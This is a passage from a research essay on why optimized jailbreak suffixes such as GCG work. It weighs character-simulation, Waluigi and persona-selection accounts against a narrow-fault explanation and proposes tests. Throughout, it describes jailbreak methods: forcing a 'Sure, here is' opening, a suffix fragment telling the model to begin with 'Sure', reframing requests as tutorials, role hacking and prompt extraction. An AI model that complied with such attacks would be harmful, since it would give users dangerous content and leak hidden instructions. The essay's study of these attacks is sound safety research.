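Other results indicate that R2D2 partly learned to react to the suffixes themselves, and its training seems to have made strange text a cue for refusal. On 100 requests that came with a supporting passage of text, it complied with 48% of the plain versions but only 21% when GCG added a suffix optimized to make it comply. With suffixes transferred from other models, it complied with none. On Zephyr, GCG raised compliance slightly, from 86% to 90%. Wei and colleagues describe something similar for readable attacks. Claude v1.3, apparently trained against harmful role-play, refused every role-play jailbreak they tried and even a harmless question in the same role-play format, but other attacks still worked on it.

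Later methods have moved away from training on strings. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) studies a method that slightly changes the lists of numbers into which a model converts the tokens of a harmful request. Each training step finds the small change that makes a harmful answer most probable, then trains the model to give a safe answer anyway. The changed input corresponds to no text, so it can't contain a role or an instruction. According to Fu and Wang, the method still defends against both optimized suffixes and readable jailbreaks. This result is easier to explain if both kinds of attack depend on a refusal that is too easy to overcome than if readable jailbreaks work purely through what they tell the model to do.

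Fu and Wang also give a mathematical reason why training against nudges should help against real text. They analyse a simplified transformer that learns to fit linear relationships from examples in its prompt, and an attacker who corrupts the last few examples, much as a suffix occupies the end of a request. They prove an upper limit on the error this attacker can cause, and the limit falls as the nudges in training grow larger. The analysis involves neither language nor refusal, so the theorem shows how protection could carry over from nudges to tokens, but not that this is why it does so in a chatbot.

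Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, left the model's weights unchanged and learned only how much to amplify or dampen some of its attention heads, the units that compute attention in each layer. They trained on 60 harmless prompts and 60 harmful ones, with the harmful prompts split equally among plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks. They tested on 2,115 new harmful prompts from nine kinds of attack, six of which had not appeared in training. The open model OpenChat-3.5 rejected 43% of these prompts before the change and 97% after it, while still answering 97% of ordinary requests. Conventional fine-tuning on the same examples produced an even higher rejection rate, but the resulting model answered only about a tenth of ordinary requests.

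An adjustment this small, learned from so few examples, cannot have taught OpenChat much about what is harmful. Most of the information needed to tell jailbreaks from ordinary requests must already have been in its activations. This is evidence that jailbreaks generally cause a failure between detecting harm and refusing, rather than preventing the model from detecting harm. It does not settle the matter for suffixes, because the training mixed them with readable attacks and the 97% is an average over all nine kinds.

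## Can a simulated character explain a suffix that describes no one?

If a jailbroken model still detects harm but no longer refuses, the jailbreak may have changed the character the model is simulating, since many characters would recognize a harmful request and answer it anyway. A role-play prompt describes such a character in plain words. Optimized suffixes contain no such description, so anyone explaining them in terms of characters has to either find a character hidden in the string or explain how the string works without one.

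### Many characters at once

The simulator account dates from 2022, when the pseudonymous writer Janus proposed thinking of a base model as a simulator that can produce any number of characters. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) applied the idea to chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They distinguish the simulator, meaning the base model and the procedure that picks its tokens, from the characters in its text, which they call simulacra. A character can behave as if it had goals, but they attribute none to the simulator.

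Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot's character to the hidden object in a game of twenty questions. A person who thinks of an object sticks with it for the whole game, while a chatbot only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up and asks what the object was, regenerating the chatbot's reply may name a different object that fits equally well. They argue that the chatbot's character is unsettled in the same way. Many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new line makes some more likely and others less.

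If x is the conversation, y a possible answer and c a character, this amounts to

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) · p(y | x, c).

Here p(c | x) is the weight of character c after the conversation x, and p(y | x, c) is the probability that this character would give answer y. A jailbreak succeeds by shifting weight to characters who would comply. The training text contains many of them because it includes novels and screenplays, and a suitable prompt can bring out a rejected lover or a rogue AI. According to Shanahan and colleagues, a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", so a jailbroken one that turns abusive has no true self to reveal.

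They offer this as a vocabulary for describing behaviour and take no position on whether the network represents characters internally. An unreadable suffix cannot refute a vocabulary, but it can show that the vocabulary is little help in predicting which prompts will work.

### The Waluigi hypothesis

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Nardo, 2023), named after the rival of the video game character Luigi, makes the bolder claim that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite. One reason is that texts that state a rule often go on to show someone breaking it. Another is that specifying a character's traits takes a lot of information, but reversing them takes very little more. A developer who has trained a model to play a polite, honest assistant has therefore already supplied most of the information needed to specify a rude, deceitful one.

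Nardo uses this to predict which jailbreaks are strong. Nardo argues that a user who tries to trick or hypnotise the well-behaved character has misunderstood the situation and will produce only "feeble jailbreaks". Because the model already gives some weight to a badly behaved character, Nardo thinks the user should treat the chatbot as stories treat such characters, for example by telling it that the user belongs to the rebellion and has come to set it free. DAN ("Do Anything Now"), the best-known jailbreak of the time, brought out a rebellious character of this kind.

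Optimized suffixes count against the prediction. They contain no rebels or plot, and if they resemble anything Nardo mentions, it is hypnosis. Yet a single suffix worked on nearly all new requests to Vicuna-7B. The hypothesis may still describe many readable jailbreaks, but it is poor at predicting which prompts are weak.

Nardo's argument about what happens after the first bad line fits suffixes better. A badly behaved character can be polite for a while, but a well-behaved one never rebels, so one rebellious line rules out the well-behaved character. Nardo conjectured that chatbots therefore tend to get stuck with the bad character. Commenters on the post objected that polite lines are evidence too. Suppose the good character always outputs A, the bad one outputs A or B with equal probability, and the two start with equal weight. Each A halves the odds of the bad character, so after ten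 its weight is 1 in 1,025, and B may never appear.

Despite the objection, a single B still settles the matter, while an A only changes the odds by a factor of two. The affirmative opening that GCG optimizes for works like a B, because a character who refuses would hardly ever begin with "Sure, here is". Once the model has written those words, nearly all the weight is on characters who comply.

### The persona selection model's reply

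The persona selection model applies the same idea to models after post-training, when one character, the Assistant, is the default. Context can still change the Assistant's traits.

Marks and colleagues discuss GCG under the label "non-semantic adversarial inputs", among the evidence that complicates their view. They doubt that the model regards the Assistant as more likely to comply with a request that contains one of Zou and colleagues' strings, and they concede that this puts the string in apparent tension with their account. They suggest that the string probably exploits "bugs" in the underlying language model that corrupt its portrayal of the Assistant, roughly as getting a story's author drunk might change a character's behaviour. On this view, the model is still playing the Assistant, but badly, and so the answer opens compliantly. The persona selection model then explains the rest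 of the answer, because an Assistant that has started to comply is most likely complying, and the language model continues accordingly.

This reply uses the character to explain only the continuation. It relies on the fault to explain the opening, which the competing-objectives account also struggled to explain. It also assumes that a compliant opening is enough to produce the rest of the answer, which experiments would have to test.

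Marks and colleagues also propose a way to tell when strange output is evidence against their persona selection model. Suppose a character in a story states that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. Either way, the author is still trying to write the character. That would not be true if, for example, the author were using the digits to send readers a coded message, and only that sort of case would count against their account. They attribute familiar blunders, such as miscounting the letter R in "strawberry", mostly to the author's limits.

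The reply likens compliance after a suffix to miscounting the letters in "strawberry", but the comparison is imperfect. A model that miscounts the letters probably can't produce the right number, whereas a model that complies after a suffix can still play an Assistant who refuses, and does so as soon as the suffix is removed. A general lack of skill therefore cannot explain the compliance, and the fault must involve some effect of the string.

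A model can also stop playing the Assistant. Marks and colleagues mention chatbots that eventually drift into text resembling their training data when told to repeat a word many times. In another example, the user's whole message was a placeholder from a programming template, and Claude Opus 4.5 responded with many lines of Python, as though the message had been part of a script. In a successful suffix attack, by contrast, the model addresses the request and continues as an Assistant's reply would. This supports their claim that the model is still playing the character when the suffix is present.

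Marks and colleagues also provide evidence for another reply, though they do not use it here. Refusal may be only partly a matter of character. They cite studies that found a small number of features specific to post-trained models, under 1% in one case, and these often relate to behaviours such as refusal. They also report that when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a document on making a biological weapon, with no user and no Assistant in it, the model always changed the subject. They describe two possible explanations. Post-training may add something like a content filter to an otherwise neutral simulation, or the Assistant's traits may leak into other text. The result therefore does not prove that a filter exists, but if one does, a suffix could disable it and leave the portrayal of the Assistant intact.

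### Could gibberish be evidence about a character?

One reader of the essay questioned its assumption that the model portrays the Assistant badly. The string might instead lead the model to infer that the Assistant's personality has changed, as if it were a stage direction telling the Assistant to give in to a desire to please.

It may seem absurd that gibberish could persuade a model of anything, because nobody of any character would write it. However, a string can be very improbable and still be good evidence. Let c be an Assistant that would comply, c′ one that would refuse, and s the suffix. Bayes' rule states that

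odds of c after seeing s = odds of c before × p(s | c) / p(s | c′).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The Assistant does not write the suffix, so p(s | c) is the probability that a user's message contains s in a conversation with an Assistant of type c.

Suppose the odds of a complying Assistant start at 1 to 999, so that a likelihood ratio of 999 would make them even. Suppose also that the suffix s is twenty tokens long, and that its probability is 10⁻⁶⁰ in conversations with a complying Assistant and 10⁻⁶³ in conversations with a refusing one. Both probabilities are tiny, but their ratio is 1,000, which is enough to make the odds slightly better than even. Any particular order of a well-shuffled pack of cards is even less probable, at about 10⁻⁶⁸, yet an order can be strong evidence of cheating if a cheat is much more likely to produce it. No single token has to provide much of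 the evidence. If the ratio of 1,000 is spread evenly over twenty tokens, each token is only about 41% more probable with a complying Assistant than with a refusing one.

Marks and colleagues doubt that the string makes the Assistant seem more compliant, which amounts to doubting that this ratio is much above 1. The string's strangeness alone does not show that they are right.

Readable text does seem to shift characters in roughly this way. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of an Assistant answering yes-or-no questions as a certain sort of person would. The five sorts included a psychopath and a moral nihilist. They then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question in the same character. Their analysis uses the logarithmic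 form of Bayes' rule:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio.

If each example adds evidence on this scale, the probability of staying in character should rise slowly, then quickly, then level off, and the researchers observed this S-shaped curve. They could also shift the curve by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, which they interpret as changing the prior odds. Their formula predicted the model's behaviour at vector strengths left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.98.

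The result shows that a model can act as if it were weighing evidence about a character, but it does not carry over directly to suffixes. Every example was a readable statement that plainly expressed the trait. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted the strength of the evidence to the model's behaviour rather than computing it from the probabilities of the text. Even with these examples, the model was not an ideal reasoner, because each further example added less than the one before, whereas independent pieces of equally good evidence should add the same amount.

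### Do the ratios track anything real?

A string with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ will almost never appear in a training set. If a model estimates that the string has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ given a complying Assistant, when the true figure is 10⁻⁶³, no training example will correct the error. The model makes this estimate by generalizing token by token from ordinary text, and small errors multiply along the string.

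The search then selects for those errors. Suppose, for example, that no string favours either kind of Assistant, so the true likelihood ratio is always 1. Suppose also that the model misestimates the ratio at each token by a random factor, typically about 1.41 in either direction. Over twenty tokens, most of these errors cancel. If they are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, only about one string in 250,000 reaches a ratio of 1,000 by accident. But a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of that length, so more than 10⁸⁴ of them would have a false ratio that large. An ordinary user would almost never type one, but a search that follows the gradient towards a compliant opening could well find one.

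On this view, the reader's objection and the reply about bugs can describe the same event. The model gives more weight to a compliant Assistant, as the reader suggested, but does so because of an error, as Marks and colleagues believe. Similarly, a drunk novelist may sincerely think a character has changed. The model's shift would be legitimate only if such strings appeared alongside compliance in the training text, or at least had something in common with text that does.

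Explaining a suffix by a simulated character risks explaining too much. Bayes' rule holds for any consistent set of probabilities over messages and answers. If "a compliant character" just means "whatever complies", then any string that raises the probability of compliance necessarily has a likelihood ratio above 1, and calling it evidence about a character adds nothing. A related complaint in the discussion under Nardo's post is that a model's output can be divided into simulated characters in more than one way, which could leave the simulator account "ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial". To avoid this, the account has to treat a character as a bundle of traits, so that evidence for one trait also changes how the model expresses the others.

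### A theorem about behaviours that training leaves behind

The best-known mathematical treatment of jailbreaks as character selection uses the same ratio. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved source of text, P₊, and an ill-behaved one, P₋:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊.

The number α is the weight of the ill-behaved source before any prompt, and good safety training makes it small. After a prompt s, the weight becomes

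w(s) = 1 / (1 + [(1 − α)/α] · [P₊(s)/P₋(s)]).

If α = 0.001 and P₋ is 999 times as likely as P₊ to produce the prompt, w(s) is one half, as in the example above.

The theorem needs two main assumptions about the ill-behaved source. It must behave badly after every prompt, with an average score of at most γ on a scale from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), where γ is negative. It must also be distinguishable from the well-behaved source. This means that in text written by P₋, each new sentence favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Wolf and colleagues then prove that for any small ε, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and that this prompt needs no more than about

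(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences.

The proof samples the prompt from P₋, the ill-behaved source. Each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by about e^β, so the odds grow exponentially with the length of the prompt and soon overcome even a tiny α. With β = 5, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.001, three sentences are enough. If training makes P₋ a million times rarer, the bound rises only to five. The theorem therefore covers any behaviour that keeps some probability, provided that its assumptions hold. Such behaviours tend to remain when training penalises drift from the pretrained model.

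Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract the ill-behaved source from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave disagreeably and used its text to prompt the original. Within a few sentences, the original often became disagreeable too, though some of its answers still tried to avoid doing so. They also estimated that β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the pretrained version. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and therefore easier to select. This conjecture is close to a mathematical form of the Waluigi hypothesis, but the evidence covers only two behaviours, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, in one family of models.

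The theorem covers only prompts that the ill-behaved source would write, and a further result by Wolf and colleagues shows that most long enough samples of such text work as prompts. A suffix comes from a search, and the ill-behaved source would not plausibly write it. The formula for w(s) applies to every string, so a suffix with a high enough ratio would also work. But β describes only the average over text from P₋, so it does not bound the ratio for strings that neither source would write. The theorem gives a reason to expect villains' speeches to remain effective after safety training, but it neither predicts nor rules out the success of GCG.

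The mixture is still useful for stating the disagreement between the reader and Marks and colleagues. The probability of compliance after a suffix is

w(s) · p₋(comply | s) + [1 − w(s)] · p₊(comply | s),

where p₋ and p₊ are the probabilities that each source would comply. A suffix that persuades the model raises w(s), so that a different character answers. A suffix that exploits a fault raises p₊(comply | s), so that the well-behaved character answers wrongly. The theorem leaves room for both, because it requires the ill-behaved source to be bad after every prompt but does not require the well-behaved source to be always good.

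### Can anything count against the reply?

Marks and colleagues accept that behaviour very unlike any person or fictional character would be evidence against the persona selection model, and they say they are unsure how complete their account is. But no behaviour could count against the theory if good behaviour were always attributed to the Assistant's character and every lapse to a bug. Applying their criterion therefore requires a way to recognize a bug other than the theory's failure to predict the behaviour. For letter counting, one can test whether the language model also gets the number wrong in other settings. Marks and colleagues do not offer such a test for suffixes.

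A drunk novelist, to use their analogy, writes everything worse, including the scenes with nothing at stake. If a suffix corrupts the portrayal of the Assistant in general, the model should also make more mistakes on harmless questions when the suffix follows them. If it does not, the suffix causes a much narrower fault than the analogy implies.

If a suffix selects a character, it should also change answers that have nothing to do with the harmful request. The essay's strongest evidence is that traits change together in training. A model trained to use archaic bird names also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Training on insecure code has produced models that express a wish to harm people. This broader change did not appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because writing bad code on request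 is weak evidence of a person's character. These results come from training rather than prompts, but the same principle should apply.

The size of the change follows from the formula for a mixture of characters. Let the suffix move the weight of a compliant character c from w to w′, and let c′ be the usual Assistant. If the suffix acts only through these weights, then for any harmless question q and answer a,

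change in p(a | q) = (w′ − w) · [p(a | q, c) − p(a | q, c′)].

Suppose the suffix raises the weight of the compliant character from 0.001 to 0.5. If that character agrees with "Rules are made to be broken" 60% of the time and the usual Assistant 10% of the time, agreement should rise from about 10% to 35%. The three explanations then predict different results on harmless questions.

| What the suffix does | Answers about values and personality | Accuracy and fluency |
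|---|---|---|
| Selects a more compliant character | Shift together, in a consistent direction | Mostly unchanged |
| Corrupts the portrayal in general | Become erratic | Get worse |
| Exploits a narrow fault in refusing or in the opening words | Mostly unchanged | Mostly unchanged |

The test would have to distinguish a change of character from a general pull towards agreement, because a suffix that makes "Sure" more likely may also make "Yes" more likely, whatever the character. The question sets that Bigelow and colleagues used would help, since each has a thousand statements and the in-character answer is "No" for half of them. A general pull towards agreement would raise the score on the "Yes" half and lower it on the "No" half, while a real change of character would raise both. The experimenters would also need to test strings of equal length from failed searches, because any noise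 might change the answers a little. They would need a readable role-play prompt as well, to confirm that the questions can detect a change of character at all.

Even then, a negative result would not exclude every character. The suffix might select an Assistant with the usual manners and opinions who is too eager to please, and most questions would not distinguish that character from the ordinary Assistant. Questions about deference would be the most informative, such as whether the Assistant gives way when a user insists on a wrong answer to a sum. If even those answers stayed the same, the supposed character would differ from the ordinary Assistant only in complying with harmful requests, and invoking it would just restate the compliance it was meant to explain.

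Nobody appears to have published this test for optimized suffixes. In the nearest evidence, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* traces GCG's effect to information that flows from the suffix to the last template tokens before the answer, and describes the mechanism as shallow. That seems to fit a narrow fault better than a change of character, but it isn't decisive, because a change of character would also have to reach the answer through those tokens.

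A consistent shift in answers would support the reader's objection. It would also help the persona selection model by removing an exception that Marks and colleagues had conceded. If the answers did not shift, their doubt about the string would look justified, but they would still have no explanation for the opening. The persona selection model is compatible with either result, so the test could show how suffixes work without testing that model much. For a stronger test, its defenders would have to specify in advance what kind of fault they expect, such as one that becomes rarer as language models get better at portraying characters.

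## Do the suffixes contain hidden requests for agreement or cues to a role?

If suffixes contained requests for agreement or cues to a role that people overlook, a semantic explanation would not need to assume faults in the model. Some suffixes do contain recognisable pieces of a request, but it is much harder to tell whether those pieces make the suffixes work.

### The phrase about "Sure"

Zou and colleagues print a suffix fragment that includes the words "please reiterate the first sentence by putting Sure". This is close to an instruction to produce the affirmative opening that the search targeted, which starts with "Sure" and repeats the request. Nothing in the loss favoured English, but the search apparently found a rough version of an instruction that people had already been writing by hand.

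Their other example, the fragment about "one sentence grammar", has no such obvious purpose, and they suspect that the readable phrase is one of many solutions. They also noticed that suffixes tended to have more visible structure when the search covered several requests and several models. That would make sense if an English instruction means much the same to every model. But they call this observation anecdotal, and they don't count the suffixes or define "structure".

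A second, even weaker clue is the word "tutorial", which appears in the string that Marks and colleagues quote when they attribute such attacks to bugs. The string also contains most of the "sentence grammar" fragment. In 2023, one member of Zou's team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which the suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5. Nearly all then worked, and changing "Generate instructions" to "Create a tutorial" was often enough. The suffix search may have found the same trick of presenting a harmful request as teaching material.

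This is a conjecture, because neither group reports what the string does without "tutorial". The team member also changed only the readable part of the prompt, so the result shows that the wording helps alongside a suffix, not that it can replace one. The same word also appears in strings with the opposite effect. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) searched for strings that would make Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse regardless of the preceding text. Three of the seven strings they print contain "tutorials", next to words for violence or other forbidden subjects. Any effect "tutorial" has must therefore depend heavily on the words around it.

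### What optimized strings contain

The refusal strings were part of a wider survey. Geiping and colleagues used GCG, mostly on Llama-2-7B-Chat, to jailbreak the model and to make it reveal its hidden instructions, promise refunds, swear or output a chosen number. They then inspected the strings and described five recurring strategies.

| Strategy | What the strings contain | How it might work |
|---|---|---|
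| Reprogramming | Commands and punctuation from computer code | The model continues as if running a program, where the rules of polite conversation do not apply |
| Language switching | Keywords in languages such as German, Russian and Chinese | The change of style leads away from the model's usual answers |
| Role hacking | Pieces of text that resemble template markers, and brackets left open | The model confuses the user's text with its own |
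| Calls to action | Words that name the task and ask for it, such as "respond Yes" | The model follows the instruction |
| Appeals to authority | Invented people beside a verb, such as "Caroline asks" | The model gives in to persuasion |

Calls to action are the kind of hidden request that would support the competing-objectives explanation. In role hacking, "role" means whose turn it is to speak, while the simulator account uses it to mean the kind of character speaking. In many role-hacking attacks, the model produced the unwanted text, closed the brackets the attacker had left open, and then behaved normally again. It seems to have been finishing the user's text before starting its own.

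The evidence that the suffixes work by persuasion is weak. A first name next to a verb may not convey authority, and the researchers already knew each string's purpose when they interpreted it.

Geiping and colleagues also varied which tokens the search could use, which tests the strategies better than inspecting the strings does. In one scenario, a car dealer's chatbot is instructed never to give refunds, and the attack tries to make it gladly offer one and ask for the customer's bank details. The successful strings contain many misspelt pieces of the reply the attack is trying to produce. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, strings of ordinary keyboard characters succeeded between 90% and 100% of the time. A string made only of words succeeded every time, while a string without letters succeeded 9.75% of the time.

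When the goal was to reveal hidden instructions, however, a string without letters succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 69% and 73% for two strings of ordinary characters. This is probably because the model already had the hidden instructions in its input and only had to repeat them, whereas the attacker had to supply the words of the refund offer. A jailbreak is more like revealing instructions than producing the refund offer, because the affirmative opening mostly repeats the request. Geiping and colleagues do print part of a jailbreak suffix that contains no letters, after which Llama-2-7B-Chat agrees to help.

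A jailbreak suffix without letters cannot spell "Sure" or "tutorial", so a suffix can work without a request in words. It could still contain other cues, such as an open bracket that invites completion. Geiping and colleagues write that they "see no evidence" that the strategies in their list "are necessary". Some of the most frequent tokens in their strings would also be hard to read as cues. These "glitch tokens" have their own entry in the vocabulary but hardly occur in the training text, so the model has little chance to learn a meaning for them.

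One of the researchers' failed attacks did produce something like a role. They searched for strings that made a list of stock refusals improbable, and Llama-2 models responded by refusing in mock Shakespearean English, with phrases such as "Verily, I say unto thee". These refusals met the search's objective because no phrase on the list was worded that way, but the models were no more willing to help. An optimized string can thus change a model's voice without making it comply. If suffixes work by selecting a character, it has to be one who complies, and a visible change in style is not enough to show that a suffix has selected such a character.

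### Garbled prompts that models can use

Experiments with harmless prompts are easier to interpret because the researchers know what each string is supposed to convey. Rakotonirina and colleagues tested individual words by replacing each token of their machine-made prompts with thousands of common tokens in turn. One garbled prompt contained "Phoenix" and led the model to write about the largest city in Arizona. With "Toronto" in its place, the model wrote about the largest city in Canada, so the city's name kept its ordinary meaning in a string with almost no grammar.

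The researchers then looked at the replacements that changed exactly one word of the output, about 3% of them all. They measured whether the original and replacement tokens were each closer in meaning to the new output word or the old one. The replacement token was closer to the new word in 59% of cases, and the original token in 48%. So the meanings of the words in a garbled prompt can contribute part of its effect, although the tendency is modest.

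Another sign that garbled prompts carry meaning is that they can work on models that weren't used to find them. Melamed and colleagues tested 100 prompts found on Vicuna on other models, and GPT-4 judged whether each response faithfully answered the original English prompt. It gave the top rating to 75 responses from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 itself and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. An accident of Vicuna's weights would be unlikely to have the same effect on all three models.

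However, the searches for these 100 prompts started from GPT-4's plain English guess at the original, so some of the meaning may have survived from that guess. Melamed and colleagues compared these prompts with ones found by starting from arbitrary tokens, and those that started from the guess matched the original better in 90% of cases. The prompts that started from arbitrary tokens were still about as good as GPT-4's guesses, beating them 54% of the time, so the search can also find a working substitute without starting from a guess.

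Duan and colleagues produced their unreadable passages in a similar way. Their search started with the words of the original passage in shuffled order, and results were much worse when they barred those words. They tried to show that the strings contain more than keywords by comparing them with other altered versions of the same arithmetic stories. In these versions, they kept the 70% of tokens that mattered most to the model and mixed in random ones. Llama-3-70B correctly answered 28% of questions about these versions and 75% of questions about the unreadable passages. But in the example they print, the shortened version is missing the number 14, which is needed to solve the problem. The comparison therefore exaggerates what the search added.

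Training experiments give somewhat better evidence. Duan and colleagues found that models trained on unreadable arithmetic problems later solved 31.8% of new unreadable problems, compared with 20.6% for models trained on the plain versions. The strings evidently contain patterns that models can learn, although the models might only be learning to skip the noise.

Jailbreak searches usually start from a row of exclamation marks, so any words in the finished suffix must come from the search. The best harmless parallel is *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024; James Zou, not the Zou of the GCG paper), which started the same way and used GCG to find twenty-token messages that make a chatbot produce an exact sentence. The search succeeded for 66% of sentences from Wikipedia on Vicuna-7B and 40% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. One sentence described Hennepin Avenue as a major street in Minneapolis,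 and the string that produced it included "wiki", "Road" and "Minnesota". The search introduced these words and kept them because they helped produce the sentence.

Even the failures look like attempts to make sense of the string. In a search for a string that would produce a sentence about an album called *Moskva* by a Russian pop group, Vicuna instead wrote a similar sentence about an album of that name by a different Russian band. Another string led Llama-2 to call the message cryptic and offer an interpretation. Similarly, when Zou and colleagues joined three real jailbreak suffixes, GPT-4 more often failed to understand the input and asked for clarification, and the success rate fell to 24.2%, below that of the best single suffix.

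A sentence about Minneapolis, though, requires much more specific content than "Sure" does. Cherepanova and Zou also found that toxic sentences were no harder to obtain than harmless ones. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rate was 55% for toxic sentences, such as threats and insults, and 40% for sentences from Wikipedia. If the model processed such a string as a request for a threat, safety training should have made it less likely to comply, as it would with the same request in English. Either the model does not process the string as a request, or its training to refuse does not extend to requests in this form. However, the two sets of sentences also differed in length and predictability, which affect how easy a sentence is to obtain.

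### Easily broken and highly improbable

Optimized strings are far more fragile than ordinary language, in which "Plese begin with Sure" conveys the same instruction as the correct spelling. When Cherepanova and Zou removed a single token from their successful strings, fewer than 20% still worked, and when they removed the punctuation, fewer than 3% did. SmoothLLM, a 2023 jailbreak defence, relied on this fragility. It made several copies of a prompt, changed random characters in each, and followed the majority of the model's responses.

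This fragility counts against explaining a suffix by its words alone. If a suffix worked because of the instruction "reiterate the first sentence by putting Sure", removing a stray bracket elsewhere should make little difference. The punctuation must also contribute to the effect, and a translation into English leaves it out.

The words in a suffix can still have an effect even if deleting one token makes the attack fail, because success is all or nothing while the underlying probabilities change by degrees. Suppose a suffix raises the probability of "Sure" as the first word from 0.0002 to 0.5, and deleting one token lowers it to 0.05. The model will now usually refuse, so the attack has failed. Yet "Sure" is still 250 times as likely as it was without a suffix, and about 70% of the effect remains on the logarithmic scale that GCG uses. Cherepanova and Zou also counted a string as successful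 only if it produced the target sentence exactly, whereas a jailbreak can succeed with many different answers.

Changing even one letter can also alter the model's input substantially, because it may split a familiar token into several unfamiliar ones and shift every token after it. In an English sentence, the model may still infer the intended word from the words around it. A string of fragments lacks that context, even if one of the fragments was a meaningful keyword.

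Natural prompts can also be fragile when the test is strict enough. Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the tokens of both kinds of prompt and measured how much the new output overlapped with the old, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.03 for machine-made prompts and 0.02 for natural ones, so sensitivity to order does not distinguish them. Melamed and colleagues found that order mattered less for garbled prompts than for the originals in the Pythia models, more in Mistral, and about equally in Vicuna. The result was clearer when they replaced single tokens with a placeholder, which generally disrupted the garbled prompts more than the originals. They had expected the garbled prompts to contain a few important keywords among tokens that the model could ignore, and this result was evidence against that.

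The other contrary evidence is that the strings are wildly improbable as text. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a sequence of n tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

Kervadec and colleagues found that short human-written prompts had an average perplexity of 600 on the smaller of their two models, meaning that the model was, on average, as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among 600 equally likely ones. Machine-made prompts averaged about 40,900. The vocabulary has 50,265 tokens, so the model predicted these prompts little better than if it had considered every token equally likely. Yet the machine-made prompts produced the right answer 43% of the time, against 29.5% for the human prompts.

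The model had clearly not learned these prompts as familiar phrases. But perplexity measures how unexpected a text is, and an unexpected text can still be understood. Duan and colleagues' models answered most questions about passages that no one would write. The strings in *Talking Nonsense* also had high perplexity, and some included plainly relevant keywords.

Kervadec and colleagues also report a result that is harder to reconcile with the idea that machine-made prompts hide an English message. Among human-written prompts for the same task, pairs that activated similar units in the network also tended to produce the same answers, with a correlation of 0.66 in the smaller model and 0.60 in the larger. For pairs of one human-written and one machine-made prompt, the correlations were 0.01 and 0.13. If a garbled prompt were just a disguised version of the human one, these correlations should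 have been higher. As with their other results, this may not hold for larger models or for jailbreaks.

### How to test a proposed reading

People easily find messages in noise, particularly when they already know what the string does. Suppose a reader finds 5% of all tokens suggestive, including words for agreeing, writing, teaching and answering. A string of twenty randomly drawn tokens would contain at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the reader also counts foreign words, names and brackets, almost every string will fit some strategy. Researchers are also likely to print their most striking examples.

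A proposed reading of a suffix should therefore make predictions that could turn out to be false. The phrase about "Sure" is a good one to test because its content is definite. If the model follows it as an instruction, deleting "Sure" should weaken the attack more than deleting an average token from the same suffix. Replacing it with "Certainly" should make answers open with "Certainly", just as replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the city. If the replacement made the attack fail instead, the token would be important, but possibly for reasons other than its meaning.

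The next test is to write the supposed message in clear English, in several wordings, and use each in place of the suffix. If that message fully explains the suffix's effect, at least some versions should work about as well. The plain request for "Sure, here's" was not a full paraphrase, because it did not ask the model to repeat the first sentence. Even a full paraphrase might fail only because safety training had taught the model to resist the clear version. To check for this, one could compare plain and garbled requests for a harmless opening, such as "Hello". Nothing should stop a model from obeying the plain request, so any advantage the garbled version still had would come from something other than evading safety training.

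Shuffling a suffix's tokens tests whether its message depends on word order, because the keywords remain but the phrase does not. If the shuffled suffix kept most of its effect, the model would be responding to the words' associations rather than to a sentence about reiterating a sentence. Since shuffling tokens breaks words that span several of them, the experimenters should also shuffle whole words. They should record the probability of the opening as well as the success rate, so that they don't miss a partial effect.

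The person who proposes a reading can still influence the ratings, so the raters should be blind. They would see successful suffixes mixed with strings from failed searches and strings optimized for other goals, such as refusing or revealing hidden instructions, and would have to say which was which. Rakotonirina and colleagues rated their own harmless prompts, but the raters could see the outputs. On a sample of 50 tokens, all four agreed 63% of the time. If blind raters did no better than chance on jailbreak suffixes, that would show that readings such as "this string asks for agreement" come from knowing the answer in advance, though it would not prove that the strings are meaningless to a model.

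## Does a suffix do more than force the opening words?

Both semantic accounts are better at explaining how a jailbroken answer continues than how it begins. This suggests that there may be very little to explain about suffixes. On this view, the string makes "Sure, here is" likely by whatever route the search happened to find, and ordinary text prediction produces the rest of the answer.

Let x be the request, s the suffix and o the affirmative opening. The probability that the model gives this opening and then complies is

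p(o | x, s) · p(comply | x, s, o).

On the deflationary view, the suffix changes only the probability of the opening words, o. Once the opening is in place, the suffix should make no further difference, so p(comply | x, s, o) should be about the same as p(comply | x, o).

Either semantic account is compatible with this, even if the suffix itself carries no message. But both would then hold only if a compliant opening is enough to produce the rest of the answer.

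### How deep safety training goes

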